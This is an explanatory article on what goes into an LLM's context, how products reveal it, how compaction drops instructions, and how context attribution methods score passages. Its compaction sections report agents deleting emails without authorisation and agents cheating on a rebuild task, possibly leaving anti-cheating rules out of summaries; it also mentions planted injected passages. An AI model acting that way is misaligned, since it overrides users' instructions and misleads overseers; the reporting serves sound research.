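# Which context an AI model used, and whether it was safe, relevant and sufficient

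## What a model is given before it answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes its answers one small piece of text at a time. What it writes depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers set during training, and on its context, all the text and other input it receives for that response. The context includes the user's question and usually much more, such as instructions from the company that runs the product, earlier messages, documents from a search, or a note about the user from months ago. Much of this never appears on the user's screen.

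An answer can be wrong, or right for a bad reason, without the user being able to tell. The context may have included an outdated document, the right document may have been there without affecting the answer, or the reply may have drawn on a private note that nobody meant to bring up. Finding out which of these happened requires asking several questions about the context that are easy to confuse with one another.

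### Tokens and the context window

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English that 100 tokens make about 75 words. Small details can affect the split. For example, "red" with a space before it can become a different token from "red" without one. The split also varies between models.

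The context window holds the context, up to a maximum number of tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives the window of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the company's current models, as one million tokens, and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. The window also has to hold the answer and, for some models, the working they generate before the visible answer, known as reasoning or thinking tokens. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's software normally removes this working before the user's next message, so text that was in the context for one answer can be gone by the next. A fuller window is not always better, because models recall particular details less accurately as the number of tokens grows.

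Long conversations eventually exceed the context window. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ChatGPT then drops part of the history. It prioritises keeping the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know that anything was dropped. Claude's software instead uses compaction, which replaces older messages with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that a summary can omit details that seem minor at the time but matter later. Either way, the conversation the user sees may differ from the one the model is working with.

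### Context and weights

A model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while software assembles a new context for each response. A model can name the capital of France with only the question in its context, because the answer appeared many times in its training text. For it to answer a question about a leave policy that a company issued after training ended, the policy has to be in its context.

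The two sources can mix, though, even within a single phrase. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a text generator to a searchable copy of Wikipedia and tested it on a standard set of factual questions. For questions where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system was still right 11.8% of the time, whereas a system that could only copy answers from passages would have scored zero. The weights probably supplied many of those answers, but perhaps not all, since a passage can hold useful clues without containing the answer word for word.

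In their other example, the system was writing a quiz clue that mentioned the novel *The Sun Also Rises*, and the researchers tracked which passage it relied on at each token. At "Sun" it relied heavily on a passage that named the book. After that, no passage stood out. When the researchers gave the same kind of generator the opening of the title and no passages, it still completed the title. So the passage seems to have led the system to the book, and the model's weights could supply the rest of the title.

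### The probability of an answer

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the context and whatever it has written so far. Software picks one of these tokens, often with an element of chance, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is how Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, define it:

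p(answer | context) = p(token 1 | context) × p(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Products like this shrink quickly. If an answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in 30,000. Researchers therefore usually work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability. It is zero for a certainty and more negative for less likely text. Taking logarithms also turns the product into a sum, which is easier to handle.

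*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for developers who use Google's models, gives the example of a model that has to label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The label "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, which is a probability of about 98%, and "Positive" has −4.8219, which is under 1%.

Log-probabilities can change when the context changes, even if the wording of the answer stays the same. Using a made-up collection of documents, Dong compared the answers a model gave with good passages, with poor ones and with none. The average log-probability was closest to zero with the good passages. Dong suggests using that average to score how well the passages support an answer, but it is unreliable for this purpose. A wrong document can also raise the probability of a wrong answer, and a fact already stored in the model's weights may score highly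 without any document.

### What goes into a context

*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a context as something that software assembles from instructions, outside knowledge, descriptions of the tools the model can use, memory, information about the current state of the user or the world, and the user's request. The request is often a small part of the context.

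Instructions can come from several parties. OpenAI labels each message in a conversation with a role: "system" for messages that OpenAI adds, "developer" for those from whoever built the application, "user" for the user's messages, "assistant" for the model's replies, and "tool" for the output of other programs. Users typically see their own messages and the replies, and may not know that the system and developer messages exist. Developers may not know what OpenAI has added. They can also insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, so the conversation history may not be a record of what was said.

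The hidden part can be large. OpenClaw is a program that runs AI models with tools. Its documentation page *Context* gives an example in which the standing instructions take up roughly 9,600 tokens, and the technical descriptions of the tools, which the user does not see as text, add about 8,000 more. In the same example, only 20,962 characters of a 54,210-character file reached the model, so someone who knew only that the file was attached would be wrong about what the model received.

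Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents for passages and adds them to the context before the model answers. Lewis and colleagues, who named the method, split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and used a trained program to turn each chunk and each question into a list of numbers. Their system found the chunks whose numbers best matched the question's and passed them, with the question, to the generator, the model that writes the answer. It scored 44.5% on the factual questions mentioned above. The best comparison model that answered from its weights alone scored 36.6%, although it was many times larger than the generator.

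RAG also lets a company update what an assistant can draw on by changing the documents, without retraining the model. The search is meant to find what NIST's *RAG*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, calls "relevant information", but it returns whatever its scoring method ranks highest. An out-of-date parental leave policy will match a question about parental leave about as well as the current one.

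In an agent, the model requests much of what enters its context. Anthropic defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request to a tool, such as a web search or a program that reads files. Software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model ends its turn. Nobody can predict exactly what the context will contain, because that depends on which pages the agent opens and what other people have put on them. Some agents also give work to other agents. A helper agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, so the main agent's context contains the summary but not the pages it was based on.

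Memory is information that a product stores about a user and can place in the context of later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It can include sensitive information if the user has shared any, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, so a stored memory may not be in the context for a particular answer.

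### A question about parental leave

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant how many weeks of parental leave she gets. Along with her question and the developer's instructions, the context holds:

- the current leave policy, which grants 16 weeks after one year's service;
- the policy it replaced, which granted 12 weeks;
- the canteen menu;
- a saved memory that she is pregnant and has not told her manager;
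- a web page that contains text addressed to the assistant.

Her start date is missing. The assistant replies: "You get 16 weeks."

Each item on the list is a segment, a piece of the context that can be judged as a whole. The simplest question about a segment is whether it was present. Some products display part of the context, and a complete record would show every segment that was present. But that record would include both policies, and it would not show which one had produced the answer.

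Comparing the model's behaviour with and without a segment shows whether the segment influenced the answer. If the assistant's answer changes to "12 weeks" when the current policy is removed, the policy influenced the original answer. That does not show that the policy supports the original answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a model misreads a sentence and, as a result, makes a false statement that the sentence does not support.

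Checking whether a segment supports the answer means comparing the two texts. The current policy supports "16 weeks after one year's service", even if the model took the figure from the web page and never used the policy. It does not quite support what the assistant said, because the assistant left out the one-year condition. The old policy fully supports "12 weeks after the old rules", but that doesn't help someone asking about her leave today.

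The menu is irrelevant to her question, but it could still have affected the answer, because irrelevant material can change what a model says. The current policy is relevant, but the context is insufficient because it doesn't include her start date, which is needed to work out whether she has completed the year. The assistant should have stated the condition or asked when she joined.

Suppose the web page gives a start date for her. The context would then contain enough to produce a definite answer, but the answer could still be false, since anyone might have written the page. Whether to trust a segment is therefore a separate question from whether it fills a gap, and it applies to instructions as well as facts. Under OpenAI's rules, text from a tool has no authority to give the model orders unless a proper instruction grants it some, though the company also says that its models do not yet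 fully follow its published rules. A segment can also be unreliable when no attacker is involved, as with the old leave policy, which is a genuine company document that has gone out of date.

The last question is whether the assistant may disclose a segment, and to whom. The saved memory about the employee's pregnancy is true, and she supplied it herself. A reply that mentions the pregnancy might be acceptable if only she reads it. If the assistant copies the same reply to her manager, it reveals something she chose to keep private, and the disclosure is worse because the memory is accurate.

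## Seeing what is in the context window

Software assembles the context, so it could show the user every word of it, but products show some segments in full, mention others and leave out the rest. A good example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands for a user who types requests into a terminal, a text-only window.

### An example session

Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a page of the product's documentation, walks through a simulated session in which a user asks Claude Code to fix a login bug. For each item that enters the context, the page gives a typical number of tokens and indicates what appears in the terminal. In the May 2026 version, the items in the main context window add up to 22,225 tokens before compaction:

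| What the user sees | Tokens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The content itself | 3,665 | The user's requests, Claude's explanations, its edits to files |
| A one-line notice | 10,490 | Files that Claude reads, search results, test output |
| Nothing | 8,070 | The system prompt, project instructions, notes from earlier sessions |

So the user sees about a sixth of the context. The figures are illustrative and would differ for a project with longer instructions or larger files.

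Most of the hidden text is in place before the user types anything. The system prompt takes 4,200 tokens, the project's standing instructions take 1,800, and notes Claude wrote for itself in earlier sessions take 680. A few smaller items bring the total to 7,850 tokens, and the user's request adds 45 more.

Some of the hidden context is in files that the user can open, including the project instructions, Claude's notes and the source files that Claude reads. The terminal gives only the names of the source files. But a file may have changed since Claude read it. In the example, Claude reads auth.ts and later edits it, so anyone who opens it afterwards sees different text from what Claude originally received.

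Some items enter the context without anyone asking for them. When Claude opens a file of a certain type, the software loads the project's rules for that type and displays a short notice. After each edit, a script tidies the code and adds a message to the context, but the terminal doesn't display that message.

Later the user asks Claude to have a subagent, or helper agent, look into how login sessions expire. The subagent takes in 9,890 tokens in its own context window, 6,100 of them from files, and returns a 420-token result to the main window. If the subagent misreads a file, the main agent may repeat the mistake without having seen the file.

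Information can also fail to reach the subagent, which loads the project instructions but not the conversation so far. If the user said earlier that Claude must not touch a certain folder, that restriction reaches the subagent only if the main agent includes it in the task description, which is 120 tokens long in the example.

### What a breakdown by category leaves out

The figures above are typical values, but users can check their own sessions with the /context command. Anthropic describes it as showing what is currently in the window and how much space it takes up. *Understanding Claude Code's /context command* (Willems, 2026) describes one display that gave token counts for the system prompt, built-in tools, tools from outside services, custom agents, memory files, messages, reserved space and free space. According to the November 2026 documentation, the command also names the instruction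 and memory files that Claude Code has loaded. Another command, /skill-doctor, arrived in September. *Claude Code v2.1.261 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) explains that it reports on the use of skills, which are sets of instructions for particular tasks, and on how much context they take up.

Seeing what is in the context window helps answer some questions. If Claude ignores a project rule, the user can check whether the file containing the rule loaded. Willems suggests a similar check when Claude seems to forget something, since the software may have dropped the information when summarising or never included it.

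The breakdown shows what kinds of information are in the context window and how much space each kind takes up. Willems also writes that it shows exactly what information Claude has access to, which is an overstatement. The "messages" category can combine the user's requests, Claude's replies and the output of tools, so its total does not show whether a particular sentence is there. The total also does not show whether a leave policy is current, because an outdated one takes up about as much space. The command describes the window at the moment the user runs it, so it may not help with an answer that Claude gave before the last compaction.

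### Sources in ChatGPT and Gemini

Consumer chatbots point to particular items behind a reply instead of measuring the whole context. OpenAI added this feature to ChatGPT in May 2026, with the model it announced in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). When a reply draws on personal information, a "Sources" button may appear below it. These sources can include items from ChatGPT's memory, such as past chats, and custom instructions, which are standing preferences the user has written. The user can open a source, mark it as relevant or not, and in some cases correct or delete it.

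OpenAI warns that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response". It describes the listed items as having contributed to personalisation, which is a claim about their influence, not about everything the context contained. The types of source OpenAI names are all personal, so the list doesn't show whether system messages or tool descriptions were present. A memory missing from the list may still have been in the context.

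ChatGPT also has a memory summary, a page where users can review what it remembers about them. This summary is incomplete too, since OpenAI says it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. Even with memory turned off, past information may still enter the context, because OpenAI may use a limited amount of it for safety reasons in rare, high-risk situations.

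Google makes a looser promise in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, its announcement of a feature that connects the Gemini chatbot to services such as Gmail and Google Photos. Google says Gemini will "try to reference or explain" the information it used from them. In the announcement's example, a driver asked about tyres for a minivan, and Gemini suggested an all-weather set and referred to family road trips it had found in his photos. Because the reply mentioned the trips, he could see where the suggestion came from and judge whether it made sense.

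"Try" leaves room for replies that use a photo and don't mention it. Google's advice in that case is to ask Gemini for more information. The user then gets another answer from the model, which is not the same as a record of what the software gave it. (Google also lets users regenerate a reply without personalisation, which comes closer to a test of what the personal information did.)

### When a log and a list disagree

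A log is a record that software keeps as it works, such as a record of every passage a search returned. A list of sources is an account a product or model gives the user alongside a reply. The technology news site VentureBeat pointed out that companies using ChatGPT can now have both, and that the two may conflict. Nothing reconciles them automatically. VentureBeat recommends that a company decide in advance which one its administrators should believe when something goes wrong.

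VentureBeat calls ChatGPT's list "model-reported", but OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether the model or other software chooses the items. A software-generated list of every memory inserted would be a good guide to what was in the context window, but the model's own report of what it used could omit items that were there or include items that weren't.

Many differences between a company's log and ChatGPT's list don't mean that either is wrong. For example, the log might show that the company's search fetched the old leave policy, while the list omits it. Both can be accurate, because the list isn't presented as complete. If the list includes a past chat that is missing from the log, the log may cover only the company's own document search, and ChatGPT may have added the chat another way.

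A log usually deserves more weight on whether something was in the context window, provided it records the text that finally reached the model. Many records don't. A search log, for example, shows what the software fetched, but a later step may have cut the passages down. *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) describes a system that keeps the full history of an agent's work but gives the model a shortened version. Each part of the history reaches the model unchanged, as a summary, as a pointer to something stored elsewhere, or not at all. An auditor who read only the full history would see much that the model never received.

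A developer's log also omits anything that the model's maker adds to the input. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini inputs of about 300,000 tokens. OpenAI's service rejected them as too long, although the documented limit was 400,000. The researchers suspected an undisclosed system prompt but had no way to check from outside. Such a prompt would have to be enormous, at about 100,000 tokens, and the service may instead reserve part of the window for the answer.

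Some AI companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in 2024, and xAI published the prompts for its chatbot Grok in 2025. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, but that is not the text of ChatGPT's system prompt. Readers can learn from a published prompt which standing instructions the company says it uses, but not which memories, documents or developer instructions were in the context of a particular conversation.

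### How compaction works

Compaction changes what is present partway through a conversation. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) expresses the operation as a formula. In words:

new history = the model's summary of (old history + an instruction to summarise)

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how this works in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent:

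1. After each of the model's turns, the software compares the number of tokens used with a limit.
2. If the total has reached the limit, the software asks the model to summarise its work so far.
3. The model writes the summary with the old context still available to it.
4. The software starts a new context, which contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

After compaction, Claude Code restores some of the context. The system prompt stays as it was, and the software reloads the main project instructions and Claude's notes from disk. According to Anthropic's online documentation in November 2026, it also rereads up to five files that Claude has used, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code restores only its location. Rules for certain types of file disappear until Claude next works on a matching file. In the example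 session, compaction reduces 22,225 tokens to about 9,100, of which the summary accounts for only about 1,700. The user sees a message that compaction has taken place, but the terminal doesn't show the summary being written.

Compaction can also happen before the window is full. On October 30, 2026, Anthropic extended idle compaction to more versions of the product. If a user leaves a conversation of more than 200,000 tokens idle, the software summarises it and may use the summary when the user's next message arrives. After a break, the model may therefore be working from a summary that leaves out much of the conversation.

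### What the summaries drop

In February 2026 an AI alignment director at Meta reported that an OpenClaw agent had rushed through deleting her inbox after she had told it to confirm before acting. The incident led Wang and colleagues to run a controlled version. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can run, to suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to carry on, which did not authorise any deletions.

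The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it. Losing the instruction made unauthorised deletion more likely, but the agent still deleted nothing in most of the sessions where it was lost.

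The researchers then tested compaction more widely. They wrote 15 "side constraints", instructions about how the assistant should work, such as drafting emails but never sending them. They placed each one at the start of 50 long histories from each of three settings: an agent using tools, an agent doing research, and ordinary chat. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long. After compaction, another model judged whether the instruction was still there. Its verdicts matched a human's in all 50 cases the human checked.

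They compared several compactors, the programs or models that shorten the history. One keeps the last five turns. LLMLingua-2 is a small trained program that selects which tokens to keep. The others are language models that summarize the history using either a prompt from Anthropic or the Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses. The table gives the percentage of instructions that survived.

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
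|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

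The paper's headline figure, that compactors kept 17% of the instructions on average, is the mean of these 24 numbers and a poor guide to any particular product. GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 50%, on longer histories of 220,000 tokens, while everything else averaged about 6%. A method that keeps only the last five turns can't preserve an instruction from the first one. The chat histories were also artificial. The researchers joined more than 100 separate conversations to make each one, so a summariser might reasonably have treated an instruction in the first conversation as out of date, although the instruction was explicitly meant to apply for the rest of the session.

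Compactors also did poorly at keeping naturally occurring instructions. The researchers found 126 such instructions in reports of software problems that coding agents had worked on, and no compactor they tested on these kept more than 28.6%.

The wording of the summary prompt affects how many of the user's standing instructions are kept. Anthropic's prompt is a general request for anything that would help the model continue, whereas the Pi prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences. When the researchers added an explicit request for standing instructions to Anthropic's prompt, the share that gpt-oss-120b kept in the chat setting rose from 1.3% to 24.8%. A separate list worked much better, preserving between 90% and 95% of the instructions. For this, the researchers had a small model read each user message as it arrived, copy out any standing instructions and attach the list to the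 summary.

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models over repeated compactions. In one test, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without copying the original, using the internet, or wrapping the original in new code. These three rules against cheating appeared only once, in the first message. On average, the first summary dropped about one rule and the tenth was missing about two, even though the prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule doesn't come back. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

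The cheating that the researchers saw began before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not start it. They suggest that the cheating may instead have led the agents to leave the rules out, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat it in a summary.

The agents' scores often did not show the loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about the same whether the software compacted early or late. Salle and colleagues think this is because an agent can reread its own files to see what it has built and what remains. Those files don't include a rule that appeared only in a message.

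They found the same pattern in 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code. The summaries kept 81% of the users' requirements overall, losing only 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The 81% is far above Wang and colleagues' 17%, partly because the two studies counted different things. More than a third of the requirements in the real sessions described the product itself, which a summary would be expected to include. For the kind of instruction that Wang and colleagues studied, the figure is probably nearer 64%. That is still much higher than for most of the compactors in their table, but too low for an instruction such as "don't delete anything".

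Developers also use software to condense an agent's standing instructions and tool descriptions. *Control Under Compression* (2026) introduces CompressAgent, a test of how this affects the agent's work. With the full text, agents completed 93.8% of their tasks. At three quarters of the length, the two best methods still scored above 92%. At 35% of the length, the methods scored between 20% and 47%, and agents failed mostly by making faulty requests to their tools. All three models tested were from the Qwen family, so performance may collapse at a different length in other models. The result suggests that a list of what is in the context window can correctly show "system prompt: loaded" even when the prompt has been shortened too much to work.

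### Present but unused

Even if a company stored the exact text of every context, including those of subagents, it would not know how the model had used that text.

Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, long histories with no compaction, then asked a question with two possible answers, one of which followed the user's earlier instruction. The model chose that answer 45.7% of the time when the instruction was in the history and 44.5% of the time when the researchers had removed it. A complete inventory of the context would have listed the instruction in the first case, even though it made almost no difference to the model's choices.

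The model could follow the instruction, complying 99.9% of the time when the researchers compacted the history and placed the instruction after the summary, just before the question. Position and length both changed between these tests, so they don't show which mattered more. gpt-oss-120b made better use of the long history, complying 65.1% of the time with the instruction and 46.1% without it, but it also did far better when the instruction came last, at 98.3%. Even a prominent position doesn't guarantee compliance. In the inbox experiment, the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

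## When a piece of context has changed the answer

A segment of context influenced the model if the model would have responded differently without it. A record of the context can't show this, so someone has to run the model again without the segment, as the researchers did when they removed the user's instruction from Qwen3-30B-A3B's history.

### Leave-one-out

Simply asking the question again without the segment can mislead. Two answers can differ by chance, and an answer can stay the same after becoming much less likely. Researchers therefore tend to keep the original answer and calculate its probability with and without the segment. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, give the formula for leave-one-out, which removes one segment at a time:

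influence of a segment = log p(answer | whole context) − log p(answer | context without the segment)

Suppose the reply "You get 16 weeks" has a probability of 0.9 with the current leave policy in the context and 0.1 without it. The policy's score is log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2. A score of zero means removing the segment didn't change the reply's probability, and a negative score means the reply became more likely without it. The old policy could have a negative score, because its figure of 12 weeks could make a reply of 16 weeks less likely.

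The score applies only to the answer under test and doesn't show what the model would have written instead. The score can also be low because the fact was already stored in the model's weights.

### How ContextCite works

Leave-one-out takes one run of the model for every segment, plus one for the whole context. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024 along with the term "context attribution", gets by with far fewer:

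1. Software splits the context into segments, usually sentences.
2. It makes a number of cut-down versions of the context, often 32, keeping or dropping each sentence at random with equal chance.
3. For each version, the model calculates the probability of the original answer. It does not write a new one.
4. Software fits a formula that predicts this probability from which sentences were present.
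5. Each sentence's weight in the formula becomes its score.

The formula is a simple sum:

log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 otherwise, w₁ is that sentence's weight, d is the number of sentences, and b is a constant. The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. ContextCite uses log-odds because, like a sum of weights, they can be any number, while a probability must be between 0 and 1.

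In one of the paper's examples, a question about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite runs the model on 32 cut-down versions of a 98-sentence context. Normally 32 results are too few to determine 98 weights, since many sets of weights would fit them equally well. ContextCite uses a fitting method called LASSO, which penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because answers tend to depend on few sentences. Here only two sentences mattered much, and the results fell into four clusters, one for each combination of those two being present or absent. In theory, the number of runs has to grow in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

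ContextCite can also score a single statement within an answer. The model then calculates the probability of that statement given the context and everything it wrote before that point. ContextCite uses the same 32 runs for every statement in the answer.

### Testing the scores

Nobody has an answer key that lists which sentences a model used, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores could predict what happens when sentences are removed. One test removes the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls. A bigger fall means the method picked sentences that mattered more.

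The other test, the linear datamodeling score, covers the rest of the sentences too. The researchers repeatedly remove sentences at random to create different versions of the context. They add up the scores of the sentences left in each version and use the totals to predict which versions make the answer most probable. They then compare this predicted ranking with the ranking by the answer's actual probability. A result of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

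The researchers ran both tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small openly available models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three methods that need less computation. One of those three adds up the model's attention weights, internal numbers that control how much each token draws on earlier ones. It came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so attention weights are not a dependable guide to which context influenced an answer.

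In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repeated the removal test on 1,000 news summaries by a Llama model. Removing the sentences that ContextCite picked lowered the summary's log-probability by an average of 0.88 when ContextCite used 8 runs and 1.38 when it used 64. The summary's probability typically fell to about 41% and 25% of its original value, respectively. Removing sentences picked for their similarity in meaning to the summary lowered the log-probability by only 0.46, which typically left about 63% of the original probability. Xiao and colleagues point out that the test favours ContextCite, which optimises for the quantity the test measures.

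Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to improve a model's answers and to find text that an attacker had planted. When Llama-3-8B answered questions again with only the highest-scoring sentences as context, its answers improved on both sets of questions they tried. Those same sentences had produced the original answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers explain that a model sometimes finds the right sentences but misreads them when there is a lot of irrelevant text around them.

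### Two passages that repeat or complete each other

ContextCite's formula adds up separate effects, which can go wrong when one passage's effect depends on another. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each of the two main ways this can happen. In the first, a user asks when the second season of the television series *Andor* comes out. One passage gives the date and another orders the model to output the same date, so either is enough to produce the answer. In the second, the user asks whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage compares Alice with Bob and another compares Bob with Charlie, so the model needs both.

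Suppose that the answer has a probability of 0.1 without the passages and 0.9 once the model has what it needs. Plain probabilities make the arithmetic easier than logarithms:

| | Either passage is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither passage | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability with one passage | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out score of each passage | 0 | 0.8 |
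| Effect of each passage on its own | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When either passage is enough, removing one leaves the probability at 0.9, so each gets a leave-one-out score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Removing both cuts the probability to 0.1, an effect that neither score reflects. When the model needs both passages, removing either one cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so each scores 0.8. The scores then add up to 1.6, twice the combined effect of the passages.

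Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. Here, passages are added to an empty context one at a time, and a passage's Shapley value is how much it raises the probability of the answer when added, averaged over every possible order. When two passages together raise the probability by 0.8, the first one added contributes the whole increase if either passage is enough, and the second contributes it if the model needs both. Each passage is first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4 in both cases.

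*Compositional RL* (2026) lists four properties, and only the Shapley value has all of them. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never changes anything gets nothing, and shares from separate games add together when the games are combined. The total here is 0.8 and the passages are interchangeable, so the first two properties are enough to set each passage's share at 0.4. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves a similar result for two AI models that always give the same output. Each gets half the credit, even though removing either one would lose nothing.

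ContextCite's scores also don't distinguish the two cases. Fitting its formula to all four combinations of the two passages, without the penalty on large weights, gives each passage a weight of about 2.2 in both cases. Only the constant b differs, and b is not one of the scores.

No single score per passage can show both redundancy and joint need. Leave-one-out measures whether the answer depends on a passage when everything else is still there, while adding the passage to an empty context measures what it can do alone. With two passages, the Shapley value is the average of these measurements, so it hides the difference between redundancy and joint need. Reporting both measurements, or removing passages together as well as separately, would reveal it. If two documents repeat the same outdated leave policy, deleting one won't fix a wrong answer. If the answer depends on combining two documents,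 deleting either will change it.

Interactions can distort leave-one-out scores even when nothing is fully redundant. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case where AI agents with three different roles worked together. Their scores were 3, 11 and 0 points under the reference calculation, but 0, 8 and 0 under leave-one-out.

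*llmSHAP* (2025) explains that the properties of Shapley values hold only if the same set of passages always gives the same result. That can fail when software compares newly written answers, because the wording varies by chance. One of the methods in *llmSHAP* stores the model's output for each set and reuses it. This makes the results consistent, but an unusual output can still skew the scores.

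### Reducing the cost

An exact Shapley calculation requires the answer's probability for every subset of the context, and 20 passages have more than a million subsets. Leave-one-out would take only 21 runs for those passages, but it can take thousands for the sentences of a long document. ContextCite uses 32 runs, so explaining an answer takes about 32 times as much computation as producing it, although the runs can be done in parallel.

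Liu and colleagues sped up leave-one-out with a set of shortcuts called AttriBoT. A language model processes text from left to right, so removing the fiftieth sentence doesn't change the model's calculations for the first 49. Storing and reusing those calculations made the work about 1.6 times faster. AttriBoT can also remove whole paragraphs first and then test individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. On questions that draw on several Wikipedia pages, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

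The biggest speedup comes from using a smaller model to score the context. A Llama model with 70 billion weights writes the answer, and a smaller model from the same family calculates how probable that answer is with and without each sentence of the context. The smaller model's scores had a correlation with the large model's own scores of 0.94 when it had 8 billion weights and 0.88 when it had 1 billion. Combining the shortcuts sometimes made the calculation more than 300 times faster, so that explaining an answer took about a thirtieth of the time it took to write it.

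AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, so it has the same problem with repeated information. If two paragraphs contain the same fact, removing either one may have little effect, and AttriBoT may discard both before examining their individual sentences.

For long contexts, TracLLM instead narrows the search in rounds. The user chooses how many passages to look for, say five out of 200. The software divides the 200 into eight groups of 25, calculates a Shapley value for each group, keeps the five groups with the highest values and splits each in half. It repeats this until each group is a single passage, which takes six rounds with no more than ten groups in each. It can keep groups that matter only in combination, because the Shapley calculation tests them together.

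TracLLM also averages only a passage's largest contributions, such as the top 20%, because a passage often adds little when the one it works with has not been added yet. In the worked cases above, this would give every passage 0.8. These scores make the passages easier to find, but they still do not distinguish repetition from joint need, and they no longer add up to the total effect. The TracLLM paper proves that the method will find all the responsible passages if either any one of them is enough to produce the answer or the model needs every one, provided that the user asks for enough passages. Real contexts may fit neither pattern.

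Wang and colleagues' experiments show how badly leave-one-out can do when information is repeated. For each question, they planted five false passages, most of which could produce the wrong answer alone, and had a search supply 50 passages as context. On one set of questions, leave-one-out identified 24% of the planted passages, ContextCite 83% and TracLLM 89%. Testing each passage on its own identified 87% and took 1.8 seconds, compared with 144 seconds for TracLLM. Testing passages individually did well because the planted passages did not depend on one another, but it would miss both passages in the question about Alice and Charlie.

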